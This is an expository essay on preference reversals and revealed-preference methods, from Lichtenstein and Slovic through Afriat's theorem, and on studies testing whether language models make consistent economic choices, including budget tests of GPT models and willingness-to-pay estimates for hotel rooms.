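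The second experiment had 49 varied pairs, so Lichtenstein and Slovic could also check which features of a bet mattered in each task. Participants chose the likely bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, but only 34% of the time when it carried the smaller loss. The size of the loss had no such effect on prices. A relatively larger prize on the long shot raised its price but did not affect choices. An analyst would have concluded that these people cared about losses after fitting weights to their choices, but about prizes after fitting weights to their prices.

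Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the prices by anchoring. A person who names a price starts from the prize, because it is already in dollars, and then adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss. The long shot needs a much larger adjustment than the likely bet, and people adjust too little. A person who compares two bets has no such starting point. One participant said his assessment of the long shot had changed when he priced it "because it wasn't being compared with something".

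The experimenter then tried to talk 11 of the 14 students in the last experiment out of their reversals, if necessary by describing a money pump. Suppose a student prices the long shot at 600 points and the likely bet at 350, but would rather play the likely bet. The experimenter sells her the long shot for 600, swaps it for the likely bet, and buys that back for 350. She has lost 250 points, and the experimenter owns both bets again. Six students changed their answers after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the pump. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

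Students may not be typical gamblers. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic described a replication on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where experienced gamblers played for real money. The gamblers also reversed their preferences, for bets with negative expected values as well as positive ones.

### Two economists try to explain it away

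Reversals threatened the theory of choice that economists use, and Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible explanations, including that participants had no reason to think hard, were indifferent, bargained by asking for more than a bet was worth to them, or distrusted psychologists, who are known to deceive people in experiments. Grether and Plott paid one group according to its decisions and another a flat fee, let participants say they were indifferent, and in some sessions asked for the exact value of a bet without mentioning a sale.

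When participants on a flat fee chose the likely bet, they put a higher price on the other bet 56% of the time. With money at stake, the share was 70%. This rules out the idea that reversals disappear once people care about the answer. It does not prove that incentives make people less consistent, because the percentages cover only pairs in which someone chose the likely bet, and payment can also change how often people do that.

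One technical objection remained, about the method used to get people to state honest prices. The experimenters drew a random offer for each bet and bought the bet if the offer was at least as high as the stated price. Under this rule, an expected-utility maximizer does best by stating the true value. Charles Holt, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in the 1980s that this need not hold for someone who violates the independence condition. Such a person might have transitive preferences and still seem to reverse them.

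### Weights that depend on the question

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, proposed that people give an attribute more or less weight depending on how they have to answer. For an option with attributes x and y, this makes the score

U_r(x, y) = α_r·F(x) + β_r·G(y)

where r is the mode of response, such as choosing or pricing, and F and G convert each attribute into a value. The weights α and β carry the subscript r because each mode has its own, and so each mode also has its own exchange rate.

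One of their examples concerned two programs to reduce traffic deaths. With the first, 500 people would die each year, at a cost of $55 million. With the second, 570 would die, at a cost of $12 million. The first program therefore costs $43 million more and saves 70 more lives, or about $614,000 per life. When people had to choose, 67% took the first program. Other people saw the same two programs with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the first program. So whether people seem willing to pay $614,000 to save a life depends on which task they are given.

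Tversky and colleagues suggested that people choosing between options tend to favor the one that is better on the more important attribute, a choice that is easy to justify, while people filling in a number have to think about quantities. For gambles, the relevant idea is compatibility, meaning that dollar amounts count for more when people set a price because the price is also in dollars.

A simplified model shows how this produces a reversal. Ignore the losses and let the value of a bet be

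prize × (chance of winning)^k

where k is the weight on the chance of winning divided by the weight on the prize, when both are on a logarithmic scale. With k = 1, the likely bet is worth $3.89 and the long shot $4.89. With k = 1.5, the likely bet is worth $3.83 and the long shot $2.70. The bets tie when k is about 1.2. A person whose k is 1.5 when choosing and 1 when pricing chooses the likely bet and asks more for the long shot. An analyst with only the choices would find that k is above 1.2, and one with only the prices would find that it is below 1.2. Both estimates would be correct for the task they came from.

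Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) reported data that were inconsistent with contingent weighting. In their account, people keep the same scales for probability and money but combine them differently. Under certain conditions, their participants seemed to add the two when they rated how attractive a bet was and multiply them when they named a price. If each $20 of prize counts as one unit, adding the chance of winning to the prize gives 1.17 for the likely bet and 1.11 for the long shot, while multiplying them gives 0.19 and 0.24. The order reverses although no weight has changed. This is harder for an analyst to handle than changing weights, because she also has to discover the formula for each task.

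### Is it the choices or the prices?

Reversals could mean that people's choices form cycles, or that their choices are consistent but their prices are inaccurate. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested these explanations by adding a sum of money to each pair of bets and asking participants to choose between the money and each bet. Their payment rule used only the order of a participant's prices, which avoided the technical objection about random offers.

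Suppose someone chooses the likely bet over the long shot, but prices the likely bet at $3.75 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter offers $4.50, which lies between the two prices. By her own prices, she should take the long shot over the money and the money over the likely bet. If she does, her three choices form a cycle. If she takes the money over the long shot instead, then $6 was too high a price. Across the reversals that allowed this test, the results were:

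| Long shot or $4.50? | Likely bet or $4.50? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Money | Long shot overpriced | 66% |
| Money | Likely bet | Both mispriced | 18% |
| Long shot | Money | Choices form a cycle | 10% |
| Long shot | Likely bet | Likely bet underpriced | 6% |

In nine cases out of ten, a single ranking could explain the choices but not the prices. The traffic programs suggest that choosing has biases of its own, so we can't conclude that choices reveal the true preferences and prices distort them. Even if one ranking fits a whole set of choices, that isn't evidence that other methods would find the same ranking.

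### An arbitrary price and its consistent successors

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested in 2003 whether people could be consistent about values they had just made up. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine and a box of chocolates. Each student wrote the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students, whatever their numbers, valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

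In another experiment, students listened to an unpleasant noise through headphones. The experimenters asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would require for further noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group for about 40. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises. The gap between the groups persisted through the session, although all the students had heard the noise and knew how bad it was.

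Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". A person who has no price for listening to a minute of noise picks one influenced by whatever number is on their mind, remembers it, and sets later prices sensibly in relation to it. An economist who saw only the later prices would infer a stable dislike of noise. She could fit a price per second and predict held-out answers without learning that a different first question would have produced a different price.

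The submarine that dives for treasure illustrates how this affects held-out accuracy. Suppose it leaves the factory with no exchange rate c between treasure and time, sets c to a random number on its first dive, and then keeps it. Weights fitted to its first hundred dives would predict the next hundred perfectly but would be useless for predicting another submarine of the same model. With language models, an analyst can easily do the equivalent of testing on another submarine by asking the same questions in many fresh conversations that begin differently, instead of fitting and testing within one.

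Researchers dispute the size of the anchoring effect. Later experiments by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects of arbitrary numbers on what people would pay for ordinary goods, and an attempt to repeat the noise experiment found a smaller effect than the original. But the logical point doesn't depend on the size, since any agent that remembers its first answer can make its later answers consistent with it.

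### The case that people discover what they want

Plott drew a different conclusion from the reversals than most psychologists did. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice to act on them. In an unfamiliar task, they act on impulse and make systematic errors. With repetition, feedback and real incentives, their choices come to match their preferences. On this view, most laboratory experiments observe people at the early stage, and a participant who prices a long shot at $6 is making a mistake that practice would correct.

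Some evidence supports him. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared choices and valuations with and without markets, and varied incentives, repetition and feedback. When people sold their bets in a repeated auction, the usual pattern of reversals faded. Collins and James (2015) contrast this result with the variations that Grether and Plott had tried, under which the reversals persisted. Experience outside the laboratory also seems to help traders. John List (2003) gave people at a sports-card show one of two items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Because he had handed out the items at random, about half of the people should have accepted. Around 45% of the professional dealers did, compared with 23% of the other visitors.

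However, practice may change what people want instead of revealing it. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that bids in repeated auctions moved toward the previous market price, which suggests that participants took that price as a hint about the item's worth. Ariely and colleagues also ran repeated auctions with their noise. Bids converged within each group, but groups that had started with a high number kept bidding more than groups that had started with a low one. If the auctions had helped people discover an existing dislike of noise, bids should have converged across groups too. The Las Vegas gamblers are weaker evidence against Plott than they first appear, because casinos give people plenty of practice in choosing bets but none in pricing them.

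If preferences exist beforehand, people who start from different anchors should end up with the same exchange rate after enough practice. If people make up their preferences while choosing, the anchor should have a lasting effect. The answer may well vary with the good, because most people have bought enough jam to know roughly what it is worth to them, but few have been paid to listen to a minute of noise.

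### Treats and staples

Two studies from 2026 put related questions to language models. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested a theory of human choice by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. In this theory, a shopper first decides what sort of purchase she is making. If jam is a treat, she attends more to quality, and if it is a staple, she attends more to price. Sun and colleagues wrote a choice between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 products. Before each question, they put a cue that suggested either indulgence, such as the shopper having just earned a small reward, or practicality, such as an ordinary purchase with no special reason.

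All twelve models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, chose the premium product more often after an indulgent cue than after a practical one, and on average more than twice as often. The increase was largest, at 248%, for the cue about a reward, and smallest, at 36%, for the cue that the shopper was paying with a gift card instead of a checking account. Without any cue, the models' choices were much closer to those after an indulgent cue, so most of the difference came from practical cues making them thriftier.

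This looks like contingent weighting, but choices can change without a change in weights. Suppose the standard jam costs $4 and has a quality score of 40, while the fancy jam costs $8 and scores 70. A shopper buys the fancy jam if the extra 30 points of quality are worth more to her than $4, or about 13 cents a point. The reward might raise her rate from 10 cents to 20 cents a point, or it might leave her rate at 10 cents and add a $2 bonus for anything that feels like a treat. Either change would make her switch to the fancy jam. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary the price and quality and measure whether she responds to each more or less than before.

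Sun and colleagues did this by raising the premium price in steps up to double and by rewriting the descriptions so that quality differed slightly. They measured the log-odds of choosing the premium product and estimated

log-odds = β_H·H + β_R·log(ratio) + β_HR·H·log(ratio) + other terms

where H is 1 for an indulgent cue and 0 for a practical one, and the ratio compares either the new price with the old one or the premium product's quality with the standard one's. The bonus for treats appears in β_H, and the change in sensitivity in β_HR. By the theory, β_HR should be positive for both price and quality, since an indulgent shopper minds a higher price less and values quality more.

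In the ten models where this could be measured, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue fitted that pattern, and 12% showed the reverse. In the other 62%, the model became more sensitive to both price and quality, or less sensitive to both. A higher β in the logit formula would also raise both sensitivities and could leave the exchange rate unchanged. So the cues reliably changed what the models bought, but much less reliably changed their exchange rate between money and quality in the way the theory predicts for people. Sun and colleagues based their predictions on earlier research on people and did not give human participants the same questions, so the comparison with people is indirect.

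Each model preferred lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue, so the choices were not random. On average, doubling the price ratio lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points, while doubling the quality ratio raised it by 44. A researcher who saw only the choices made after one kind of cue would find a sensible shopper, much as an economist would find a sensible dislike of noise among Ariely's students. In smaller open models, earlier questions also affected later ones. Sun and colleagues placed eight example questions about other products, without answers, before a question that had no cue. The models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight examples had practical cues and 74% of the time when all eight had indulgent cues.

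Larger models weren't consistently steadier. The largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive to cues as the smallest, but in the Qwen 3 family the two largest models were less sensitive than the two smallest. When Sun and colleagues let the Qwen models reason before answering, the cues' effect on choices did not shrink in any of the four models, and it grew in two. If the effect came from limited capacity to think, more reasoning should have reduced it.

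Sun and colleagues suggest another explanation: the models are shopping for a user, and may infer from the cue what she wants. Someone who mentions a reward probably does want the nicer jam, so an assistant that buys it is not necessarily being inconsistent. The gift card's effect is harder to explain this way, because the shopper keeps any money she doesn't spend. That cue had the smallest effect, which fits the idea that models respond partly to information about the user, but 36% is still a large increase for a detail that doesn't change the products or their prices.

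### Copying a choice without its reason

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) asked whether a model copies people's choices even when those choices reveal no preference. They told ChatGPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, both old models by then, about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. In one version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would do the same, so these choices show only that a Tana is worth no more than 28/26 Tenits to these people. The models then had to state whether they preferred a guaranteed sum in one currency or a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

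Both models accepted the certain sum more often when it was in the currency that people had chosen. The effect was about as strong as in a version where people had given up money for their favorite currency by taking 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. In its explanations, ChatGPT-4o inferred in every run that people preferred the chosen currency. It made the same error as an analyst who treats a one-sided limit on an exchange rate as an estimate of the rate.

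The models copied less when the guaranteed sum was 5 instead of 10, which made copying expensive. In the version with a real preference, 37.5% of runs favored the popular currency when doing so cost nothing, and 17% did when it halved the expected payment. The models therefore weighed conformity against money.

The other experiments concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Its strength, λ, is the number of dollars of possible gain that make up for one dollar of possible loss. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated it from coin tosses with a $6 gain on one side and a varying loss on the other. An agent that accepts a loss of $4 and refuses a loss of $5 has a λ between 1.2 and 1.5, and they recorded the midpoint, 1.35.

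When the prompt described an experiment whose participants were loss-averse, Qwen 2.5's loss-aversion coefficient, λ, averaged 1.74. When the participants had sought gains instead, it averaged about 0.94. It made almost no difference whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43. ChatGPT-4o also followed the reported results, but less closely. Its λ was 1.09 without any research in the prompt, 1.79 with the abstract of a review that reported a human λ of 1.96, and 1.04 with a reanalysis of the same data, co-written by Yechiam, that reported 1.07.

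Yechiam and Tarabeih think that papers about a bias can in this way teach the bias to a model. Their experiments are weak evidence for that claim, because the prompts restricted the models to the information provided. A model that has to answer only from a paper on how people gamble may reasonably describe those people. The experiments also changed the prompt and not the training data, so they can't show how a model acquired the λ it has without such a prompt. They do show that λ measured after such a prompt mostly reflects the paper. When ChatGPT-4o considered all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time, the reported behavior affected its answers only where the possible loss equaled the possible gain.

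## GPT's spending choices under a budget

Preference reversals appear when an analyst asks about the same bets in two ways. Economists can also look for inconsistency using one kind of question, by giving someone money to spend and changing the prices. Suppose an agent has $10 for apples and bread. On Monday, when an apple costs $1 and a loaf $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday, when an apple costs $2 and a loaf $1, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. It has bought more of each good on the day that good cost more.

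On Monday, the agent could have bought Tuesday's basket for 4·1 + 2·2 = $8 and had $2 left for more food, but it bought 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday, it could have bought Monday's basket, also for $8, but it didn't. If more food is better, no utility function over baskets explains both purchases, because each basket would need a higher utility than the other.

### Afriat's theorem

Write x_t for the basket that the agent buys on occasion t, p_t for the prices, and p_t·x_s for the cost of basket x_s at the prices of occasion t. Basket x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s when

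p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t

which means that the agent bought x_t when it could have afforded x_s. It is revealed preferred to x_s if a chain of such comparisons leads from one to the other. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that

if x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, then p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s.

If the agent's purchases rank x_t at least as high as x_s, then x_t must have cost at least as much as x_s when the agent bought x_s.

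The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if the purchases maximize some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function within each budget. Concave means that the utility of a mixture of two baskets is at least the weighted average of their utilities. The function has to be strictly increasing because a constant one, like Shah's construction, would fit any purchases.

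The theorem also supplies a calculation. The purchases pass if there are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that, for every pair of occasions,

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t·p_t·(x_s − x_t).

Here u_t is the utility of basket t, and λ_t is the value of an extra dollar on occasion t. For the agent above, the inequalities are u_2 − u_1 ≤ −2λ_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ −2λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible.

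Now suppose the agent had bought 4 apples and 3 loaves on Monday, and 3 apples and 4 loaves on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost $11 on the other day, so there is no contradiction. With u = 0 and λ = 1 on both days the inequalities hold, and Afriat's method gives the function

U = min(apples + 2·loaves − 10, 2·apples + loaves − 10).

Under this function, an agent with more apples than loaves gives up two apples for a loaf, while an agent with more loaves than apples gives up only half an apple. So one scalar function fits, but only if its exchange rate depends on what the agent already has. An agent maximizing a weighted sum, which has a fixed exchange rate, would spend everything on one good unless that rate equaled the price ratio, which was two apples per loaf on Monday and half an apple per loaf on Tuesday.

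The smoother function U = −(apples^−1.41 + loaves^−1.41) also fits both purchases. If an apple cost $1 and a loaf $1.50, the first function would predict 4 of each, and this one about 4.4 apples and 3.7 loaves.

### Measuring how badly a test fails

A single slip in a long series of purchases is enough to violate the axiom, so economists usually report a score, the critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, one shrinks every budget by a factor e between 0 and 1, and counts x_t as directly revealed preferred to x_s only if

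p_t·x_s ≤ e·p_t·x_t.

The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In the first example, both comparisons become 8 ≤ 10e. Each basket counts as strictly better than the other when e is above 0.8, but they tie at 0.8, so the index is 0.8. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets one minus the index as the share of the budget that a person may be wasting, which here is up to 20%.

A trader could collect that money. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) works through a nearly identical case. On Monday the trader sells the agent its chosen basket for $10 and spends $8 on the basket it will choose on Tuesday. On Tuesday she sells the agent that second basket for $10 and replaces the first for $8. She ends with her original stock and $4 of the agent's $20.

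Passing the test does not protect an agent from every such trader. Suppose someone buys one loaf at $1 when poor and ten loaves at $2 when rich. This satisfies the axiom, because the poor shopper couldn't have afforded ten loaves, but a trader who bought nine loaves at $1 and sold them to the shopper at $2 would make $9. As Lanier and colleagues explain, ruling out this kind of profit requires a stricter condition, under which a dollar adds the same utility on every occasion.

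The index has two weaknesses. It depends on the worst contradiction in the data, so one mistake can determine the score for all 25 choices. It can also miss a contradiction that involves an exact tie. If the agent had bought 3⅓ of each good on Tuesday, that basket would have cost exactly $10 on Monday. The purchases would violate the axiom, but any reduction in e, however small, would remove the violation, so the index would be 1. Andrews (2026) proves in *Revealed Rationality* that, under mild conditions, drawing prices at random makes such ties essentially impossible.

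### What a random chooser would score

A high score is informative only if a careless agent would have scored lower. If the agent has $10 on one day and $20 on the next at the same prices, it can't contradict itself, because it can buy anything on the second day that it could buy on the first. Contradictions are possible only when the budget lines cross.

The lines in the apple example cross at 3⅓ of each good. The agent contradicts itself only if it buys fewer than 3⅓ apples on Monday and fewer than 3⅓ loaves on Tuesday. An agent that picked a random point on each line would do each of these a third of the time and both a ninth of the time, so it would pass eight times out of nine. Adding budgets makes random choosers more likely to fail because the number of pairs that could conflict grows quickly, to 300 for 25 budgets. Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers simulate random choosers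 on the budgets they plan to use and report how many fail.

### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first large test of this kind on a GPT model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. They told the model to act as a human decision maker and gave it 100 points to divide between two goods, at prices that changed from task to task. In the risk tasks, the goods were two assets, only one of which would pay out. In the other tasks, they were money today and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Each run had 25 budgets, and they did 100 runs for each of the four pairs of goods, for 10,000 choices in total. They also recruited 347 Americans for the same tasks. Of their simulated random choosers, 99.9% violated the axiom, so choosing at random would almost never pass the test.

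They then changed the presentation in two ways. One version stated prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of the original "1 point = X units", with the same budgets. The other replaced the free division of points with a list of 11 options. The table gives the average efficiency index.

| Goods | GPT-3.5 | People | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
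| Money now or later | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or other | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original version, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs for each pair of goods had no violations. An agent that always spent everything on meat would also have no violations, so Chen and colleagues checked that GPT bought less of a good when its relative price rose. It did so more reliably than the people did.

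They went on to estimate the utility function, using the form

U = (α·x_1^ρ + (1 − α)·x_2^ρ)^(1/ρ)

for food and for sharing money, and a closely related one for risk and time. The weight α applies to the larger payout, the money today, the model's own money or the meat. The parameter ρ determines how the exchange rate changes with quantities, and ρ = 1 gives a plain weighted sum.

| Goods | α, GPT-3.5 | α, people | ρ, GPT-3.5 | ρ, people |
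|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Money now or later | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Money for self or other | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

GPT, unlike the people, valued a stranger's money almost as much as its own. With both parameters near ½, it would give up about one unit of meat for a unit of tomatoes if it had equal amounts, about two if it had four times as much meat, and about three if it had nine times as much. Its exchange rate between meat and tomatoes therefore depends on how much of each it has, even though the fit is nearly perfect.

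GPT's estimates are also nearly the same for all four pairs of goods, while the people's differ widely. If α and ρ are exactly ½, the best way to divide the points is in proportion to the units a point buys. When a point buys 3 units of meat or 1 of tomatoes, for example, 75 points go to meat and 25 to tomatoes. A program that applied this rule without knowing what the goods were would produce these estimates and an index of 1. We can't tell from the estimates whether GPT did this, so they are only weak evidence that it was weighing meat against tomatoes.

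The drop after the rewording is hard to reconcile with stable preferences, since the budgets were identical. When the task was sharing money, 88% of runs scored below 0.9, and GPT tended to buy slightly more of a good when it was more expensive. People also became less consistent, but not by as much. Chen and colleagues guess that GPT followed phrases common in text, choosing an equal split when the price format was unfamiliar and "all or nothing" when it saw a list.

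They computed each score within one wording, so high scores under two wordings would not show that the same utility function fits both. Suppose the agent in the apple example had made its Monday purchase under one wording and its Tuesday purchase under the other. Each wording alone would give an index of 1, but the combined data would give 0.8. An analyst who fits a separate function to each wording can therefore miss the inconsistency between them.

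### Later models

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four models newer than GPT-3.5: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 on both tasks, and a list of 21 options no longer lowered their scores significantly. The list still lowered the small models' scores. In the risk tasks, Llama's fell from 0.953 to 0.853 and Qwen's from 0.980 to 0.902.

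The small models also did much worse when they had to answer all 25 tasks in one reply, and Qwen's score in the risk tasks fell to 0.739. In the standard procedure, each question came with the earlier questions and answers, so a model could keep to whatever it had done first, as Ariely's students did with their prices for noise.

Wang and colleagues did not include reworded prices among their three main variations, so their results don't show whether larger models have overcome the problem. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which studied investment choices, suggests that they have not entirely. The models tested responded coherently to economic content, like textbook rational agents, but their choices also changed with features that should make no economic difference.

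### A budget for moral opinions

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, extended the test to survey answers. He asked 39 models to rate five statements from 0 to 5, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, or to risk harming a few people to save many. Survey answers have no prices, so he created artificial ones. In one round, the answers had to add up to 12, with the first counting double. In others, a different answer counted double, or some answers counted downward from 5, so a model could agree more with one statement only by changing its answer to another. After one unrestricted round, each model completed 160 such rounds, each time choosing from 100 randomly drawn sets of answers.

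The list might not include a model's preferred answers, so even a consistent model could violate the axiom. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, scored higher than at least 95% of the simulated choosers. Luck alone would produce about two such scores, so some of the seven probably had a pattern in their answers. The other 32 could not be distinguished from random choosers at that level. Several of the models had chosen "Option 1" every time.

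One of the seven passed with an index of only 0.333, which would be very poor for a shopper but was enough to beat random choice on these lists. An index of 0.95 would not be enough if random choosers also reached it.

Seror also fitted a utility function with an ideal answer and a weight for each statement. All seven models had ideal answers between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale, and roughly equal weights. He treats these estimates as secondary because none of the models fully satisfied the axiom. A random chooser would probably also look neutral, since the rounds push answers up and down about equally often. Llama 3.2 1B strongly disagreed with all five statements in the unrestricted round, but its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. The model may have been hiding milder opinions, as Seror suggests, or the estimates may mostly reflect noise.

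### Playing an economist

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports that assigning a role makes a model less consistent. Wen had OpenAI's o1-mini divide points between two goods, in the manner of Chen and colleagues, in the role of a biotechnology expert, an economist or a basic agent. The basic agent had an average index of 0.916, the economist 0.298 and the biotechnology expert 0.127. Wen attributes this to specialists concentrating on the goals of their field, such as safety, at the expense of overall efficiency.

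To get an index near 0.127 with $10 to spend and one good eight times as expensive as the other, the agent would have to spend everything on the more expensive good, then do so again after the prices were swapped. A model that misread which good was cheaper would do this, so the low scores may reflect a misunderstanding rather than a specialist's priorities.

The basic agent also violated the axiom in 99 cases, against 88 for the biotechnology expert, so the two differ only in the size of their violations. Wen lists an index of 0.873 for GPT and attributes it to Chen and colleagues, but they reported at least 0.997 for each pair of goods. Wang and colleagues tried 14 personas, including various occupations, on four models and found no significant effect on the index. Personas did change what the models chose in other games, such as how much money they would accept from another player. Wen's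 software allowed each round to start in a fresh conversation, so his agents may not have had the record of earlier choices that Wang and colleagues' models had. On the present evidence, a role can change a model's preferences, but it is doubtful that roles generally make them inconsistent.

### Consistency as a training signal

Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes using such tests to evaluate and train models. A developer would generate many shopping problems, collect the model's choices, and penalize it by one minus the efficiency index. This requires no human ratings or correct answers. Afriat's theorem works in both directions, so if the choices satisfy the axiom, the same data contain no other evidence against utility maximization. Andrews suggests similar penalties based on two other theorems. One would penalize stated probabilities that let a bettor win for certain. The other would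 penalize investment choices under uncertainty that don't fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function. He doesn't know of anyone who has tried the investment test on a language model.

To address the problem of wording, Andrews proposes that the developer describe the same budgets in several ways and pool the answers, so that a model with a different utility function for each wording would be penalized. He would still keep the role fixed within each batch, since there is no clear reason why a model should have the same preferences when acting as a retiree as when acting as a student.

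The penalty doesn't determine what a model should maximize. A model could incur no penalty by always spending half its money on each good, whether the goods were meat and tomatoes or medicine and cigarettes, because that maximizes the product of the two quantities. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as a supplement to other training signals. He reports no experiments of his own, but among the evidence he cites is work by Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), who trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfied the axiom and found that it then predicted real consumers' choices substantially better. That model was forecasting other people's purchases, which is a different task from making consistent choices of its own.

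## Willingness to pay estimated from a language model's choices

Budget tests check whether any utility function fits an agent's purchases. When economists want the exchange rate, they often run a discrete choice experiment. They make up options that differ in price and several other attributes, ask people to choose between them, and fit the logit formula with utility as a weighted sum of the attributes, including price. The willingness to pay for an attribute is its coefficient in that sum divided by the price coefficient, with the sign reversed.

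Suppose the fitted coefficients for hotel rooms are 0.6 for a sea view and −0.02 for each dollar of the price. A sea view then adds 0.6 to a room's utility and a $30 price increase subtracts 0.6, so the view is worth 0.6/0.02 = $30 to the chooser. *Efficient and Accessible Discrete Choice Experiments* (2025) describes this number as what the average respondent would pay for one level of an attribute relative to a base level. A sea view would probably be worth less relative to a garden view than relative to a view of a car park.

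### Hotel rooms in Hong Kong

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, applied the method to language models. They told each model that it was the assistant of a user who relied on it for all decisions, described two hotel rooms, and required a one-letter answer. They took the room attributes, and estimates of human willingness to pay for comparison, from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues of a Hong Kong hotel. A room could have a city or a harbour view, be on the 10th, 18th or 26th floor, and cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. It could also include access to the hotel club, alcohol in the free minibar, a guest smartphone and a refundable booking. These attributes allow 480 rooms, which Reusens and colleagues paired at random to make 240 questions.

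The table gives the estimates, in Hong Kong dollars per night, when the prompt contained no information about the user.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Alcohol in minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
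| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models' estimated willingness to pay was lower than people's for the harbour view, but higher for the club and a refundable booking. Two of Llama's estimates are above HK$1,600, the largest possible price difference between two rooms. The questions could not test whether Llama would pay that much for the club alone, so the estimate depends on assuming that every extra dollar matters equally.

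Reusens and colleagues could not get usable estimates from four smaller models. Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first room, and some fits had a positive price coefficient, meaning that a higher price made a room more likely to be chosen.

The order of the rooms affected the larger models' choices too. The fitted model includes a constant for the second room, which was −1.98 for Llama 3.3, so Llama would choose the first of two identical rooms 88% of the time. Dividing this constant by the price coefficient, as for any other attribute, gives a value of about HK$960 a night for being listed first, nearly twice Llama's estimate for the harbour view. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the two rooms in every question, the estimate for the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama, rose from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o, and barely changed for Gemini.

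The wording of the prompt also affected the estimates. The original prompt mentioned that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Without those details, Llama's estimate for the club fell from 1,874 to 864. A longer description of the harbour, with sunsets and famous people's boats, nearly doubled Gemini's estimate for the view and more than quadrupled those of the other two models. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this. However, some of the change could be reasonable, because a club that serves breakfast is better than one that may not. Their three paraphrases, which kept the content the same, are a fairer test of consistency. Gemini's estimates changed little between them, while Llama's varied widely and were sometimes negative.

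### Students and business travelers

Information about the user had larger effects. In one version, the user was on a business trip, and their company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The estimate for club access rose to HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini. In the human study, business travelers valued it at HK$513.

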